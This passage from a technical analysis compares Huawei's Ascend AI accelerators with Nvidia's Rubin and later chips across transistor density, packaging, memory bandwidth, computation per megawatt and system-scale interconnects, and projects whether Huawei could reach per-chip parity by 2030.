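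If Nvidia kept Rubin's proportions of logic and memory, 2.5 times the area would hold about five large dies, or five stacks of dies, instead of two. The reported cancellation of the four-die Rubin Ultra suggests Nvidia may not use all the space TSMC offers. Larger packages bend more as they heat up, and one bad connection can waste a lot of expensive silicon and memory.

### AMD, Google and Amazon

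AMD's MI455X, part of its MI450 line, beats Nvidia's Rubin on some measures, at least on paper. It has 432 GB of memory, 50% more than Rubin, and 23.3 TB/s of bandwidth, 21% more. AMD advertises 40 petaFLOP/s at FP4, slightly above Rubin's dense speed. TechRadar cautions that neither company's bandwidth figures come from benchmarks.

Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, and focus less on maximising the speed of each chip. Google's TPU v7, from 2025, reaches about 4.6 petaFLOP/s at FP8, roughly a quarter of Rubin's speed, but Google connects up to 9,216 of these chips in one system. Amazon lists its Trainium3, also from 2025, at about 2.5 petaFLOP/s at FP8. A Chinese chip could therefore match some US chips years before it matched Nvidia's. But the forecast is about the leading US chips, so its targets must come from Nvidia and AMD.

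### Targets for 2028 and 2030

No one has published a speed for Feynman, so any target has to be an estimate. The simplest estimate assumes that Nvidia replaces Rubin's two dies with two stacks of the same size, and that speed rises in proportion to footprint density. Feynman's dense FP4 speed would then be about 78 petaFLOP/s (35 × 500/224).

| Best US chip first shipped by the end of | Target | Dense FP4 (petaFLOP/s) | Dense FP8 (petaFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
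|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Low | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 2028 | Middle | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| 2028 | High | 160 | 80 | 60 |
| 2030 | Low | 80 | 40 | 30 |
| 2030 | Middle | 160 | 80 | 60 |
| 2030 | High | 310 | 155 | 110 |

The low target for 2028 assumes that Feynman is late and Rubin Ultra is only slightly faster than Rubin. It would also fit if Feynman arrived on time but had arithmetic units in only one layer, since A16 is at most 16% denser than N3P. The middle target assumes that Feynman ships in 2028 with two full stacks and about the bandwidth that Epoch AI expects for Rubin Ultra. The high target assumes four stacks and twice as much memory. TSMC's packages should be large enough for that by 2028, but Nvidia would have to solve the manufacturing problems that reportedly ended the four-die Rubin Ultra and supply much more power to each package.

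For 2030, the low target is a two-stack Feynman that arrives a year or two late and has no successor yet. The middle target is a four-stack package, either a larger Feynman or the next generation, which Epoch AI thinks could ship by 2030. The high target in the table is based on four more years of growth at the recent rate. From the H100 in 2022 to Rubin in 2026, dense FP8 speed rose 8.8-fold and memory bandwidth 5.7-fold.

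The scaling could underestimate the speed of future chips, because Nvidia has also improved its arithmetic circuits. By Nvidia's figures, Rubin has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell but 3.5 times its dense FP4 speed. The scaling could also overestimate speed, because heat and power limits may force stacked layers to run more slowly than Rubin's single layer. Memory capacity is too uncertain for a useful target, since plans for Rubin Ultra alone range from 192 GB to 1 TB.

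In the middle case, a Chinese chip in 2030 would need to reach 80 petaFLOP/s at FP4 to match a US chip from 2028. That is 40 times the speed of the Ascend 950. Matching a US chip from 2030 would require 80 times the Ascend 950's speed.

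## From density to the performance of one chip

Higher density would provide only part of the 40-fold increase in speed that Huawei would probably need to match a US chip of 2028. A chip's peak speed is roughly the product of six factors:

peak FLOP/s = density × logic area × layers × share used for arithmetic × operations per transistor per cycle × clock speed

The first three (with density measured for a single layer) give the number of transistors. Only some of these do arithmetic, because the chip also needs caches, control circuits and connections. The number of operations each arithmetic transistor contributes per clock cycle depends on the circuit design and the number format. Clock speed is the number of cycles per second.

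Power and memory can keep a chip below this speed. If the package can't get enough current or get rid of the heat, the chip has to slow down, and if data arrive too slowly, the arithmetic circuits sit idle. Within those limits the factors multiply, so a designer stuck with low density can make up for it by improving the others.

### Where Rubin's lead comes from

Nvidia's Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the Ascend 950, at both FP4 and FP8. The table divides this gap among the factors, assuming that Rubin's two compute dies are each close to the maximum size of 850 mm².

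| Factor | Ascend 950 | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, Bohr formula (MTr/mm²) | 113 | 224 | 2.0 |
| Logic area (mm²) | About 800 | About 1,700 | 2.1 |
| Layers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Arithmetic share, operations per transistor and clock speed, combined | Not published | Not published | 4.2 |
| Dense FP4 (petaFLOP/s) | 2 | 35 | 17.5 |

Density explains only a factor of two in the speed gap between the Ascend 950 and Rubin. An Ascend 950 with Rubin's density and no other changes would reach about 4 petaFLOP/s, a ninth of Rubin's speed. Density may contribute even less, because Nvidia probably uses faster, less dense cells for parts of Rubin.

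The remaining factor of 4.2 is harder to divide among causes. Nvidia increased the share of Rubin's compute dies available for arithmetic by moving input and output circuits to separate dies, according to Epoch AI. A purported photograph of the Ascend 950PR suggests that Huawei did the same. But Huawei also used some of the 950's area to make it easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips applied each instruction to a whole block of numbers, which uses silicon efficiently but doesn't suit software written for Nvidia's chips. The 950 can also run many small threads that each handle their own data, as Nvidia's chips do. This can help customers use more of the chip's peak speed, but it doesn't raise that peak.

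Nvidia's lead in operations per transistor comes partly from circuits designed for low-precision numbers. These circuits can be much smaller because they multiply fewer digits. Multiplying two numbers with four significant binary digits, as in a common FP8 format, takes 16 one-digit multiplications, compared with four for numbers with two significant digits, as in FP4. Rubin does about 2.2 times as much FP4 arithmetic per transistor as Blackwell. Huawei can make similar gains without EUV machines.

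Clock speed depends more on the foundry. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that Huawei can't match the clock speeds that leading processes allow at a given voltage. TSMC's N6 also offers cells with three fins per transistor, which switch faster than the Kirin 9030's two-fin cells. Two of the Kirin's three types of processor core couldn't sustain their rated maximum speeds. This is only indirect evidence about Ascend chips, whose designers can run many arithmetic units at a moderate speed.

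A chip that uses more units to do seven times as many operations per second draws seven times as much power if the energy per operation stays the same. SMIC's older transistors therefore limit how much performance Huawei can gain by adding silicon, even if it can build the packages.

### The Ascend roadmap

Huawei announced its current approach in September 2025. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of the company's rotating chairmen, promised a new generation every year with twice the computing power of the last. He also said that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes for a relatively long time. He later told Chinese media that "gaps still exist between Huawei and Nvidia in terms of individual chips", according to RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*.

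At the Huawei Connect conference on 17 September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman David Wang moved up the launches of both versions of the Ascend 960. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reported that the 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Wang also named a chip for 2029, the Ascend 980. The specifications below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, and the manufacturing processes come from Epoch AI.

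| Chip | Date | Process | FP8 (petaFLOP/s) | FP4 (petaFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Early 2025 | 7 nm class, partly from TSMC | Not supported | Not supported | 128 | 3.2 |
| 950PR | Early 2026 | N+3 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | Late 2026 | N+3 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4.0 |
| 960DT | Early 2027 | N+3 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | N+3 | 2 | 8 | 192 | 2.4 |
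| 970 | 2028 | Probably N+4 | 3.6 | 14 | 288 | 14.4 |
| 980 (preliminary) | 2029 | Not stated | 7.2 | 28 | 384 | 38.4 |
| 990 | Around 2030 | Not stated, with LogicFolding | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Everything after the 950 is a company target. Huawei had the 950PR in mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as promised. The new dates for the 960 are less clear. 杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, reports that the 960DT will be "ready" (就绪) in early 2027, which could mean a stage before volume shipments. A timeline in Caixin gives 2030 or 2031 for the 990.

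The September revision cut Huawei's FP8 target for the Ascend 970 by 10% and raised its FP4 target by 75%. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists the earlier targets as 4 petaFLOP/s at FP8 and 8 at FP4. The new ones are 3.6 and 14. From the 960PR onwards, Huawei's chips are about four times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, whereas Rubin is only twice as fast at FP4. Tom's Hardware infers that Huawei substantially reworked its circuits for low-precision arithmetic.

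Any comparison therefore depends heavily on the number format. If the Ascend 980 meets its targets, it will have 80% of Rubin's speed at FP4 but 41% at FP8. The FP4 figure applies to running models that still give good answers with 4-bit numbers. Huawei says its 4-bit format, HiF4, is more precise than the alternatives, which would make 4-bit numbers usable for more tasks. For work that needs 8 bits, the improvement between 2026 and 2029 is 7.2-fold instead of 14-fold.

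### More silicon in each package

The Ascend 950 has about 40% less logic silicon than the 910C because its dies are smaller. Huawei probably made them smaller to keep yields acceptable, since it can no longer rely on TSMC for many of its dies.

At 16-bit precision, the 950 may be slower than its predecessor, the Ascend 910C. According to Xu, a system of 384 910C chips delivers up to 300 petaFLOP/s, or 0.78 petaFLOP/s per chip. If the 950 is half as fast at 16 bits as at 8, which is typical, it reaches 0.5 petaFLOP/s. Its advance came from supporting smaller number formats. Epoch AI's method of converting chips into H100-equivalents uses 16-bit speed for the 910C and FP8 speed for the 950. By that method, the 910C is equivalent to 0.79 H100s and the 950 to 0.51.

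Huawei can't get the planned yearly doubling from SMIC's processes, because the 950 and 960 both use N+3, and N+4 is only about 20% denser. Epoch AI, writing about Huawei's earlier targets, therefore described the plan as largely a packaging roadmap, based on larger dies, more dies per package, or both. Better circuits now account for much of the planned gain at FP4, but Epoch AI's argument still fits FP8, where planned speed roughly doubles each year.

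The amount of silicon this could take is large. Suppose the arithmetic share, the operations per transistor and the clock speed all stayed as they are in the 950:

- The Ascend 970 would need three times the logic area (3.6 / 1.2), which is 2,400 mm² or six dies of 400 mm².
- The Ascend 980 would need six times the area if it also used N+4, which is 4,800 mm² or twelve such dies. With N+5 it would need about ten.

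Twelve dies would take up slightly more area than TSMC's largest package of 2026, which also has to hold memory. To hit the target, Huawei will therefore probably have to either also improve its FP8 circuits or build exceptionally large packages. If it doubled the FP8 speed of each transistor, six dies would be enough for the 980.

Large packages also reduce yield, even when the manufacturer tests every die beforehand. The 950DT has two logic dies and four memory stacks. If each part had a 99% chance of surviving assembly, 94% of such packages would work. With twelve logic dies and sixteen memory stacks, only 75% would work. But China can draw on the experience of companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, which have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades.

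### A projection to 2030

Doubling the Ascend 950's speed every year gives 32 petaFLOP/s at FP4 (2 × 2⁴) and 16 at FP8 in 2030, both slightly below what Rubin reached in 2026. For 2029, Huawei's new roadmap lists 28 petaFLOP/s at FP4, above the 16 that yearly doubling gives, and 7.2 at FP8, slightly below the 8 that doubling gives.

The cases below vary the assumptions. They set power and memory limits aside, and the last column uses the targets estimated for US chips.

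| Best Ascend chip in 2030 | FP4 (petaFLOP/s) | FP8 (petaFLOP/s) | Highest US target reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed doubles only every two years after the 960PR | 23 | 5.7 | None |
| The 990 slips to 2031, leaving the 980 | 28 | 7.2 | None |
| The 950 doubles every year | 32 | 16 | None |
| The 990 is a 980 with the first folded Kirin's 54% gain in density | 43 | 11 | Low for 2028, at FP4 only |
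| The 990 doubles the 980 | 56 | 14 | Low for 2028, at FP4 only |
| The 990 doubles the 980, and a full second layer of logic doubles it again | 112 | 29 | Middle for 2028 and low for 2030 at FP4; low for 2028 at FP8 |
| The 990 has four times the 980's package area and the Kirin's folding gain | 172 | 44 | Middle for 2030 at FP4; middle for 2028 and low for 2030 at FP8 |

If Huawei roughly keeps to its plans, its best chip in 2030 should reach 28 to 56 petaFLOP/s at FP4 and 7 to 14 at FP8. That is about as fast as Nvidia's Rubin at FP4 and much slower at FP8. The upper end of the FP4 range would match a US chip of 2028 only if Nvidia's next chip, Feynman, is late or gains little from stacking.

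The case with a full second layer is unlikely for 2030. The first folded Ascend would need arithmetic circuits throughout both layers, whereas the first folded Kirin mostly puts logic on top of cache. Huawei would also have to double performance by other means in the same year and be able to cool the resulting chip.

The very large package is even less likely. The 980 may already need 2,400 to 4,800 mm² of logic, so four times as much would cover 9,600 to 19,200 mm². The largest package TSMC plans for 2028 is about 11,900 mm², and that includes memory.

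### The 30 kW chip and what counts as a chip

Some commentators on Huawei's roadmap refer to a 30 kW chip, which they interpret as a wafer-sized processor. The text of He's May paper mentions no such chip and gives no power consumption for any Ascend. It does predict more than a hundredfold growth in "hardware integration" by 2035, and it describes supplying power through the back of a chip instead of its edges, which a wafer-sized processor would need.

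The amount of heat is consistent with the wafer interpretation. The largest square that fits on a standard 300 mm wafer is about 450 cm², so 30 kW spread over it would be 67 W per square centimetre. An 800 mm² AI chip that draws 500 W produces a similar 63 W per square centimetre. In TSMC's largest planned package for 2028, 30 kW would come to about 250 W per square centimetre, even averaged over the whole package. But the 30 kW figure could also refer to a module of several packages, so it doesn't prove that Huawei plans a wafer-sized processor.

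Such a processor could match Nvidia "per chip" with the silicon that China has now. At the Ascend 950's 2.5 teraFLOP/s (0.0025 petaFLOP/s) per square millimetre, it would reach about 112 petaFLOP/s at FP4, which is three times Rubin's speed and 40% more than the middle target for 2028. Huawei would get this speed by using 56 times as much silicon as in an Ascend 950.

| | Wafer-sized chip with Ascend 950 silicon | Rubin |
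|---|---|---|
| Logic area (mm²) | 45,000 | About 1,700 |
| Dense FP4 (petaFLOP/s) | 112 | 35 |
| Dense FP4 per mm² (teraFLOP/s) | 2.5 | 21 |
| Power (kW) | 30 | 2.5, including its share of the site |
| Dense FP4 per kW (petaFLOP/s) | 3.7 | 14 |

The same 30 kW would run 12 Rubin packages, which together reach 420 petaFLOP/s. Both Huawei and Nvidia would have better silicon by 2030. The US company Cerebras already sells wafer-sized processors, so a Chinese one would need to be compared with those instead of with Rubin.

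A wafer-sized chip has to work despite its defects. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, the rate in Epoch AI's phone chip example, a 450 cm² processor would have about 117 defects. Its designers would need to include spare cores, and connections that route data around faulty cores.

Huawei already avoids the per-chip comparison by selling very large systems. He writes that the company's internal name for a rack of closely connected chips is "System-as-One-Chip". Xu compared a planned system of 8,192 Ascend 950DTs with Nvidia's NVL144, the Rubin rack, and said Huawei's system would have 56.8 times as many processors and 6.7 times the computing power. By those figures, each Nvidia processor has 8.5 times the computing power of an Ascend. NVL144 counts dies, and each package holds two, so the ratio per package is about 17. Huawei's own comparison is consistent with the gap in the two companies'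 specifications.

### Memory bandwidth

A chip reaches its peak speed only if it does enough arithmetic with each byte it reads from memory:

usable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The Ascend 950DT needs 500 operations per byte read from memory to reach its FP4 peak, while Rubin needs about 1,820. At 5,000 operations per byte, both run at full speed, and Rubin is 17.5 times as fast. At 200, memory bandwidth limits the Ascend to 0.8 petaFLOP/s and Rubin to 3.8, so Rubin is only 4.8 times as fast. Memory bandwidth often limits chips in this way when they generate a model's answer.

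The next table shows how Huawei's planned chips compare with the Rubin of 2026, using Rubin's lowered bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s.

| Chip | FP8, share of Rubin's | FP4, share of Rubin's | Bandwidth, share of Rubin's | Operations per byte needed for FP4 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT (2026) | 6% | 6% | 21% | 500 |
| 960DT (2027) | 11% | 11% | 50% | 420 |
| 970 (2028) | 21% | 40% | 75% | 970 |
| 980 (2029) | 41% | 80% | 200% | 730 |

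The gap is smaller in bandwidth partly because Nvidia has raised bandwidth more slowly than arithmetic speed, so a four-year lag leaves Huawei less far behind. Huawei also chooses to give its DT chips more bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic. Memory is on separate dies, so SMIC's density doesn't limit it directly.

Judging by specifications alone, the forecast of parity comes closest to being true for bandwidth. The Ascend 980's 38.4 TB/s would exceed the middle target of 30 TB/s for a US chip of 2028, and the low target for 2030. But the figure is preliminary, and it depends on memory that Chinese companies can't yet make.

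Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind the leading products. The current generation is HBM4, so China is at about HBM3. A stack's bandwidth is its number of data wires times the speed of each wire. HBM3 and its faster version, HBM3E, both have 1,024 wires per stack and reach roughly 0.8 and 1.2 TB/s, respectively. HBM4 has 2,048 wires per stack, and each of Rubin's eight HBM4 stacks provides 2.4 TB/s.

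Each of the 950DT's four memory stacks provides 1 TB/s of bandwidth, between HBM3 and HBM3E. Huawei also lists a version of the chip with the same bandwidth but 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB. Epoch AI thinks this version has stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve, because CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing the shorter stacks.

The memory in the 950PR may not be HBM. Xu called it a low-cost HBM of Huawei's own design, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, because the modules in the purported photograph are too far from the logic dies for HBM.

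Huawei hasn't said how many memory stacks its later chips will have, but dividing the planned bandwidth by plausible stack counts gives the bandwidth each stack would need. With eight stacks, the 960DT would need 1.2 TB/s from each by early 2027, equal to HBM3E. The 970, also with eight, would need 1.8 TB/s from each in 2028, which fits Epoch AI's view that its memory would fall between HBM3E and HBM4. With eight stacks, the 980 would need 4.8 TB/s from each, more than the 3.9 TB/s Epoch AI assumes for Rubin Ultra's HBM4E. With sixteen, it would need 2.4 TB/s from each, the same as Rubin's HBM4.

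So Chinese memory makers would have to match 2026's HBM4 by 2029, and Huawei would have to fit twice as many stacks into the package. Splitting the logic into many small dies would help by providing more edge for memory connections. If Chinese HBM reached only HBM3E speeds by then, sixteen stacks would give the 980 about 19 TB/s. That would equal Rubin's bandwidth but meet only the lowest target for 2028.

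### From peak speed to useful work

Software can change a chip's real performance as much as several years of hardware development. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one software framework and 9,228 with another, at a similar speed for each user. Huawei's software, CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it returned to Nvidia chips.

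That attempt used older chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei says its tests of the 950DT have gone well and expects many Chinese developers to start training models on it in 2027. More developers would find more faults for Huawei to fix, and the 950's support for Nvidia-style threads should make their programs easier to adapt.

Huawei also expects its large systems to keep each chip busier. Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026) reports a simulation of 100,000 chips in which grouping them into systems of about 4,000 raised the share of peak speed they used 2.75-fold. 杨 reports that the comparison was with ordinary eight-chip servers. Huawei says that communication takes more than 40% of training time in such servers, but eliminating a 40% share would make training only 1.67 times as fast. For a 2.75-fold gain, the chips must originally have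 spent at least 64% of their time waiting or working inefficiently. Nvidia's 72-chip racks already avoid some of that waiting, so even if the simulation is accurate, Huawei would gain less on Nvidia than the 2.75-fold figure suggests.

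## Computation per megawatt

A fixed power supply limits how many chips a data centre can run, so the data centre's total speed depends on computation per megawatt. According to the makers' specifications, Huawei's 2026 systems do about a tenth as much low-precision arithmetic per megawatt as Nvidia's Rubin. Stacking transistors to increase density would barely narrow this gap on its own, because stacked transistors use about as much energy as they would side by side.

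### Where the energy goes

Each time a chip charges and discharges a wire or the gate of a transistor, it uses energy:

energy per switch = capacitance × voltage²

power = energy per switch × switches per clock cycle × clock speed + leakage

Halving the clock speed halves the power but also halves the work, so it saves no energy by itself. Lowering the voltage saves energy but makes the transistors slower. A new manufacturing process saves energy because smaller transistors have less capacitance and can reach the same speed at a lower voltage.

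Much of the energy goes into moving numbers rather than multiplying them. A wire's capacitance grows with its length, so fetching a number from across the chip takes more energy than fetching it from nearby. Fetching it from the memory stacks takes still more, as does sending it to another chip. Copper cables carry fast signals for only about a metre, and beyond that the system has to convert them into light and back.

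Outside the chips, power supplies lose some energy as heat, and pumps, fans and chillers use more for cooling. In Nvidia's example of a 100 MW site, facility overhead takes 20 MW and losses in the racks take 10 MW. Failures, restarts and pauses to save progress waste another 10 MW, leaving 60 MW for AI work. A figure for computation per megawatt is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the power is for the chip, the rack or the site.

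### What stacking saves

Two identical stacked layers of SMIC's N+3 logic have twice the density of one layer. At the same voltage and clock speed, they do twice the work on twice the power, so computation per watt stays the same. TSMC claims a 4.2-fold gain in energy efficiency between its 7 nm and 1.4 nm processes. Stacking layers to match the density of a 1.4 nm process does not by itself provide any of that gain.

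LogicFolding can recover part of it by shortening the wires and allowing a lower voltage. Huawei's 41% power saving on a phone processor core came mostly from cutting the voltage from 1.1 V to 0.9 V. Everything else reduced the remaining power by only about 12%. Phone cores need a high voltage because they must finish single tasks quickly. AI chips can already run at lower voltages because they spread their work over many arithmetic units. The AI block in Huawei's previous phone chip, for example, ran at 0.85 V.

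The table shows what a similar saving would require in an AI chip that starts at 0.85 V, assuming that folding doubles the number of arithmetic units and that shorter wires save 12%. It covers only the logic and excludes leakage.

| | Speed | Power | Computation per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat chip, 0.85 V | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Folded chip, 0.85 V, same clock speed | 2 | 1.76 | 1.14 |
| Folded chip, 0.70 V, half the clock speed | 1 | 0.60 | 1.68 |

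The 41% saving could therefore carry over to the logic of an AI chip, but only if Huawei used the extra transistors to run the chip slowly. The folded chip would then be no faster than the flat one. If Huawei wanted the full increase in speed, the saving would be about 12%.

Memory, links and power supplies would also reduce the gain, because the saving applies only to the logic. Assuming logic uses 60% of a system's power, a 41% saving on the logic would cut the total by about 25%. The system would then do 1.33 times as much computation per megawatt, compared with 1.69 times for the logic alone.

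### Huawei's systems against Nvidia's

SemiAnalysis published the best-known comparison in April 2025. Patel and colleagues found that the CloudMatrix 384 delivers 300 petaFLOP/s at BF16 but draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. They estimated that it uses 2.5 to 2.6 times as much power as Nvidia's rack per unit of computation, 1.9 times as much per unit of memory bandwidth, and 1.2 times as much per unit of memory capacity.

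*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates that 42 CloudMatrix systems draw about 23 MW, or 0.55 MW each. Given that estimate, the ratios from SemiAnalysis imply that the GB200 rack draws about 134 kW.

The makers publish rack power for the newer systems. Huawei's *Atlas 950 SuperPoD Product Specifications* list about 100 kW for a cabinet of 64 Ascend 950DTs. Nvidia gives a maximum design power of 227 kW for the 72-chip Rubin rack. One exaFLOP/s per megawatt in the table equals one teraFLOP/s per watt.

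| System | Power of rack or system | BF16 (exaFLOP/s per MW) | FP8 (exaFLOP/s per MW) | Dense FP4 (exaFLOP/s per MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 (2025) | 550 kW | 0.55 | Not supported | Not supported |
| GB200 NVL72 | 134 kW | 1.4 | Not compared | 5.4 |
| Atlas 950 cabinet (2026) | 100 kW | 0.31 | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| Rubin NVL72 (2026) | 227 kW | 1.3 | 5.6 | 11.1 |
| Rubin's lead over Atlas 950 | | 4.1 times | 9.4 times | 9.7 times |

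Nvidia's Rubin does about as much 16-bit (BF16) arithmetic per megawatt as the GB200, and Huawei's new cabinet does less than its predecessor. Part of Huawei's decline may come from losing TSMC's dies, and part may not be real, because the cabinet's power figure is rounded and could be a maximum that it rarely reaches. Both companies' recent progress comes from smaller number formats, and Nvidia has gained far more from them.

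Rubin's rack power works out at 3.15 kW per package, but Nvidia plans to fit 40,000 packages in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW each. At 3.15 kW they would need 126 MW before cooling, so Nvidia must be assuming that they run below maximum power, and dividing Rubin's full speed by 2.5 kW would overstate its efficiency. Nvidia sells software that shifts unused power between racks, and says it can fit up to 40% more chips into the same site if the cooling water can be as warm as 45°C. As a cross-check, Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* lists about 225 kW for a different rack with 64 Rubin packages, which gives 10 exaFLOP/s per megawatt at FP4.

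Some commentators put FP4 efficiency at under 3 teraFLOP/s per watt for the 950DT and at 21 for Rubin. These are chip-level figures, so they should be higher than the rack-level figures of 1.1 and 11.1, which account for processors, switches and power losses. But Rubin's 21 is probably based on its sparse speed of 50 petaFLOP/s, which would imply a plausible 2.4 kW per package. The dense speed of 35 petaFLOP/s would imply only 1.7 kW, little more than half the package's share of rack power.

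The sparse speed relies on discarding two of every four values during the calculation. Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy, according to *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026). At 2.4 kW, Rubin's dense efficiency would be about 15 teraFLOP/s per watt, at least five times the 950DT's if the commentators are right about Huawei's chip. Rubin's lead is larger at rack level because the 950DT's cabinet seems to use much more power outside the AI chips. At 3 teraFLOP/s per watt, the 950DT would draw 0.67 kW of its 1.56 kW share of the cabinet's power.

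### Nvidia's claims for Rubin

Nvidia and its customers report gains of 2 to 30 times in tokens per second per megawatt for Rubin, depending on the workload and the baseline. This measure depends on memory, links and software as well as arithmetic.

The cloud company CoreWeave ran the DeepSeek R1 model on Rubin and reported 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as on the GB200. The comparison was at about 150 tokens per second for each user, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. But the GB200 result dated from 2025, and its software has improved a great deal since. Ibarra and colleagues compared the Rubin result with their own July 2026 tests of the GB300, a more recent Blackwell system:

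- Up to 100 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt.
- At 200 tokens per second, it produced about four times as many.
- At 300 tokens per second, it produced 5.4 times as many, but the GB300 could barely run at that speed.

The twofold gain matches the specifications, since Rubin's peak FP4 arithmetic per megawatt is 2.1 times the GB200's. The larger gains occur when the chips serve each user faster, because they then process fewer requests together and memory bandwidth matters more.

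Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports the largest gain, also over the GB300. Nvidia replayed recorded sessions of AI agents writing code with DeepSeek V4 Pro, in which the context can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The 30-fold gain is at the most favourable point on the curve, so it isn't a general measure of Rubin's efficiency. But it suggests that comparisons of peak arithmetic could understate Nvidia's progress on long agent sessions.

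### SuperPoDs

Huawei has responded to Nvidia's faster chips by linking many more of its own into a single system. This can raise the system's total speed and keep its chips busier, but it doesn't lower the energy per operation.

In the CloudMatrix 384, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes 48 nodes of eight Ascend chips, spread over 12 racks. Bandwidth between nodes is less than 3% lower than within a node. Each node has seven switches, which connect to a second level of switches in four more racks. Each second-level switch has 48 ports, one for every node, which limits the system to 48 nodes, or 384 chips. To connect more nodes in the same way, Huawei would need switches with more ports or a third level of switches.

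The Atlas 950 SuperPoD adds more levels. A cabinet holds 64 chips, 16 cabinets form a group of 1,024, and eight groups form the full system of 8,192. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) reports that the links are electrical within a cabinet and optical between cabinets. The machine Huawei showed in July had 1,024 chips, the largest configuration in its product specifications.

TechRadar's *Huawei debuts its Atlas 950 AI SuperPoD at MWC 2026* (2026) gives a total bandwidth of 16.3 petabytes per second for the full system. This total adds up how much data all the chips can exchange with the network, about 2 TB/s each, though the product specifications give a lower figure of 1.68 TB/s per chip. Nvidia's total for a Rubin rack measures something different, so the two are not directly comparable. Huawei's figure is about 63 times the 260 TB/s that Nvidia first announced, or about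 75 times the rack's total after Nvidia's cut to 3 TB/s per chip.

In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can use their full bandwidth at once, whichever chips they communicate with. In the SuperPoD, data for a distant chip pass through several shared links, which can become congested. A fair comparison would use bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of a system can send data to the other half, but Epoch AI says Huawei doesn't publish it.

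The large system particularly suits mixture-of-experts models, which consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. With the experts spread over more chips, each chip stores and runs fewer of them. Many of the messages between chips are small, so the bandwidth of each link matters less. But software has to keep most of the traffic local, or the chips will draw power while they wait for data.

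Optical links use a noticeable but modest share of the power. In September, Huawei (2026) launched the Atlas 960E, a system of up to 4,096 chips with a new optical component called Hi-ONE. Huawei says 5,500 of these components replace 48,000 conventional optical modules and save more than 550 kW, or about 134 W per chip. The comparison is fair because both sets have almost the same total capacity, at 38 to 40 petabits per second.

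Hi-ONE saves power by omitting a signal-processing chip. Huawei (2026) separately announced a saving of about 66%, which implies that conventional optics would use about 200 W per chip and Hi-ONE about 70 W. Each Atlas 950 chip's share of its cabinet's power is 1,560 W, so better optics could improve computation per megawatt by perhaps 10%, a small part of the improvement Huawei needs.

At full size, the Atlas 950 would need far more power than Nvidia's equivalent. Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure* lists 128 compute cabinets and 32 communication cabinets. The compute cabinets alone would draw 12.8 MW and deliver about 15 exaFLOP/s at FP4. TechRadar's *The battle of the SuperPods* (2026) compares the system with 576 Nvidia Rubin chips and gives their sparse speed, 28.8 exaFLOP/s. Their dense speed is 20 exaFLOP/s, and their eight racks would draw 1.8 MW.

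Huawei lists 16 exaFLOP/s at FP4 for the Atlas 960E but no total power. If each chip's share of the system's power stayed at 1.56 kW, the system would deliver 2.5 exaFLOP/s per megawatt. If that share doubled along with speed, the system would deliver about 1.25. Rubin would be roughly four to nine times as efficient. NDTV Profit's *Huawei Steps Up AI Chip Race With 11 New Chips* (2026) also reports Huawei's claim that its Atlas 960 is 2.3 times as fast as the Atlas 950 in training and 2.5 times as fast at running models with 10 trillion parameters. These are gains in speed, so they don't show how much power the Atlas 960 uses.

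### Software and utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculations. Low utilisation wastes power because a waiting chip still draws power through leakage, its clock and its memory. Software affects utilisation through how well it divides work among chips, schedules their communication and chooses routines for each calculation. Huawei's CANN software also translates programs written in tools such as PyTorch into instructions for Ascend chips.

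SiliconANGLE reports that CoreWeave's software optimisations raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months. Huawei's CANN software may have even more room to improve. Huawei has made it open source, and 陶 counts more than 3,500 active developers a month. Epoch AI expects Chinese AI companies to help Huawei find and fix bottlenecks, because their shortage of computing power gives them a strong incentive to use it well. Epoch AI still considers CANN years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

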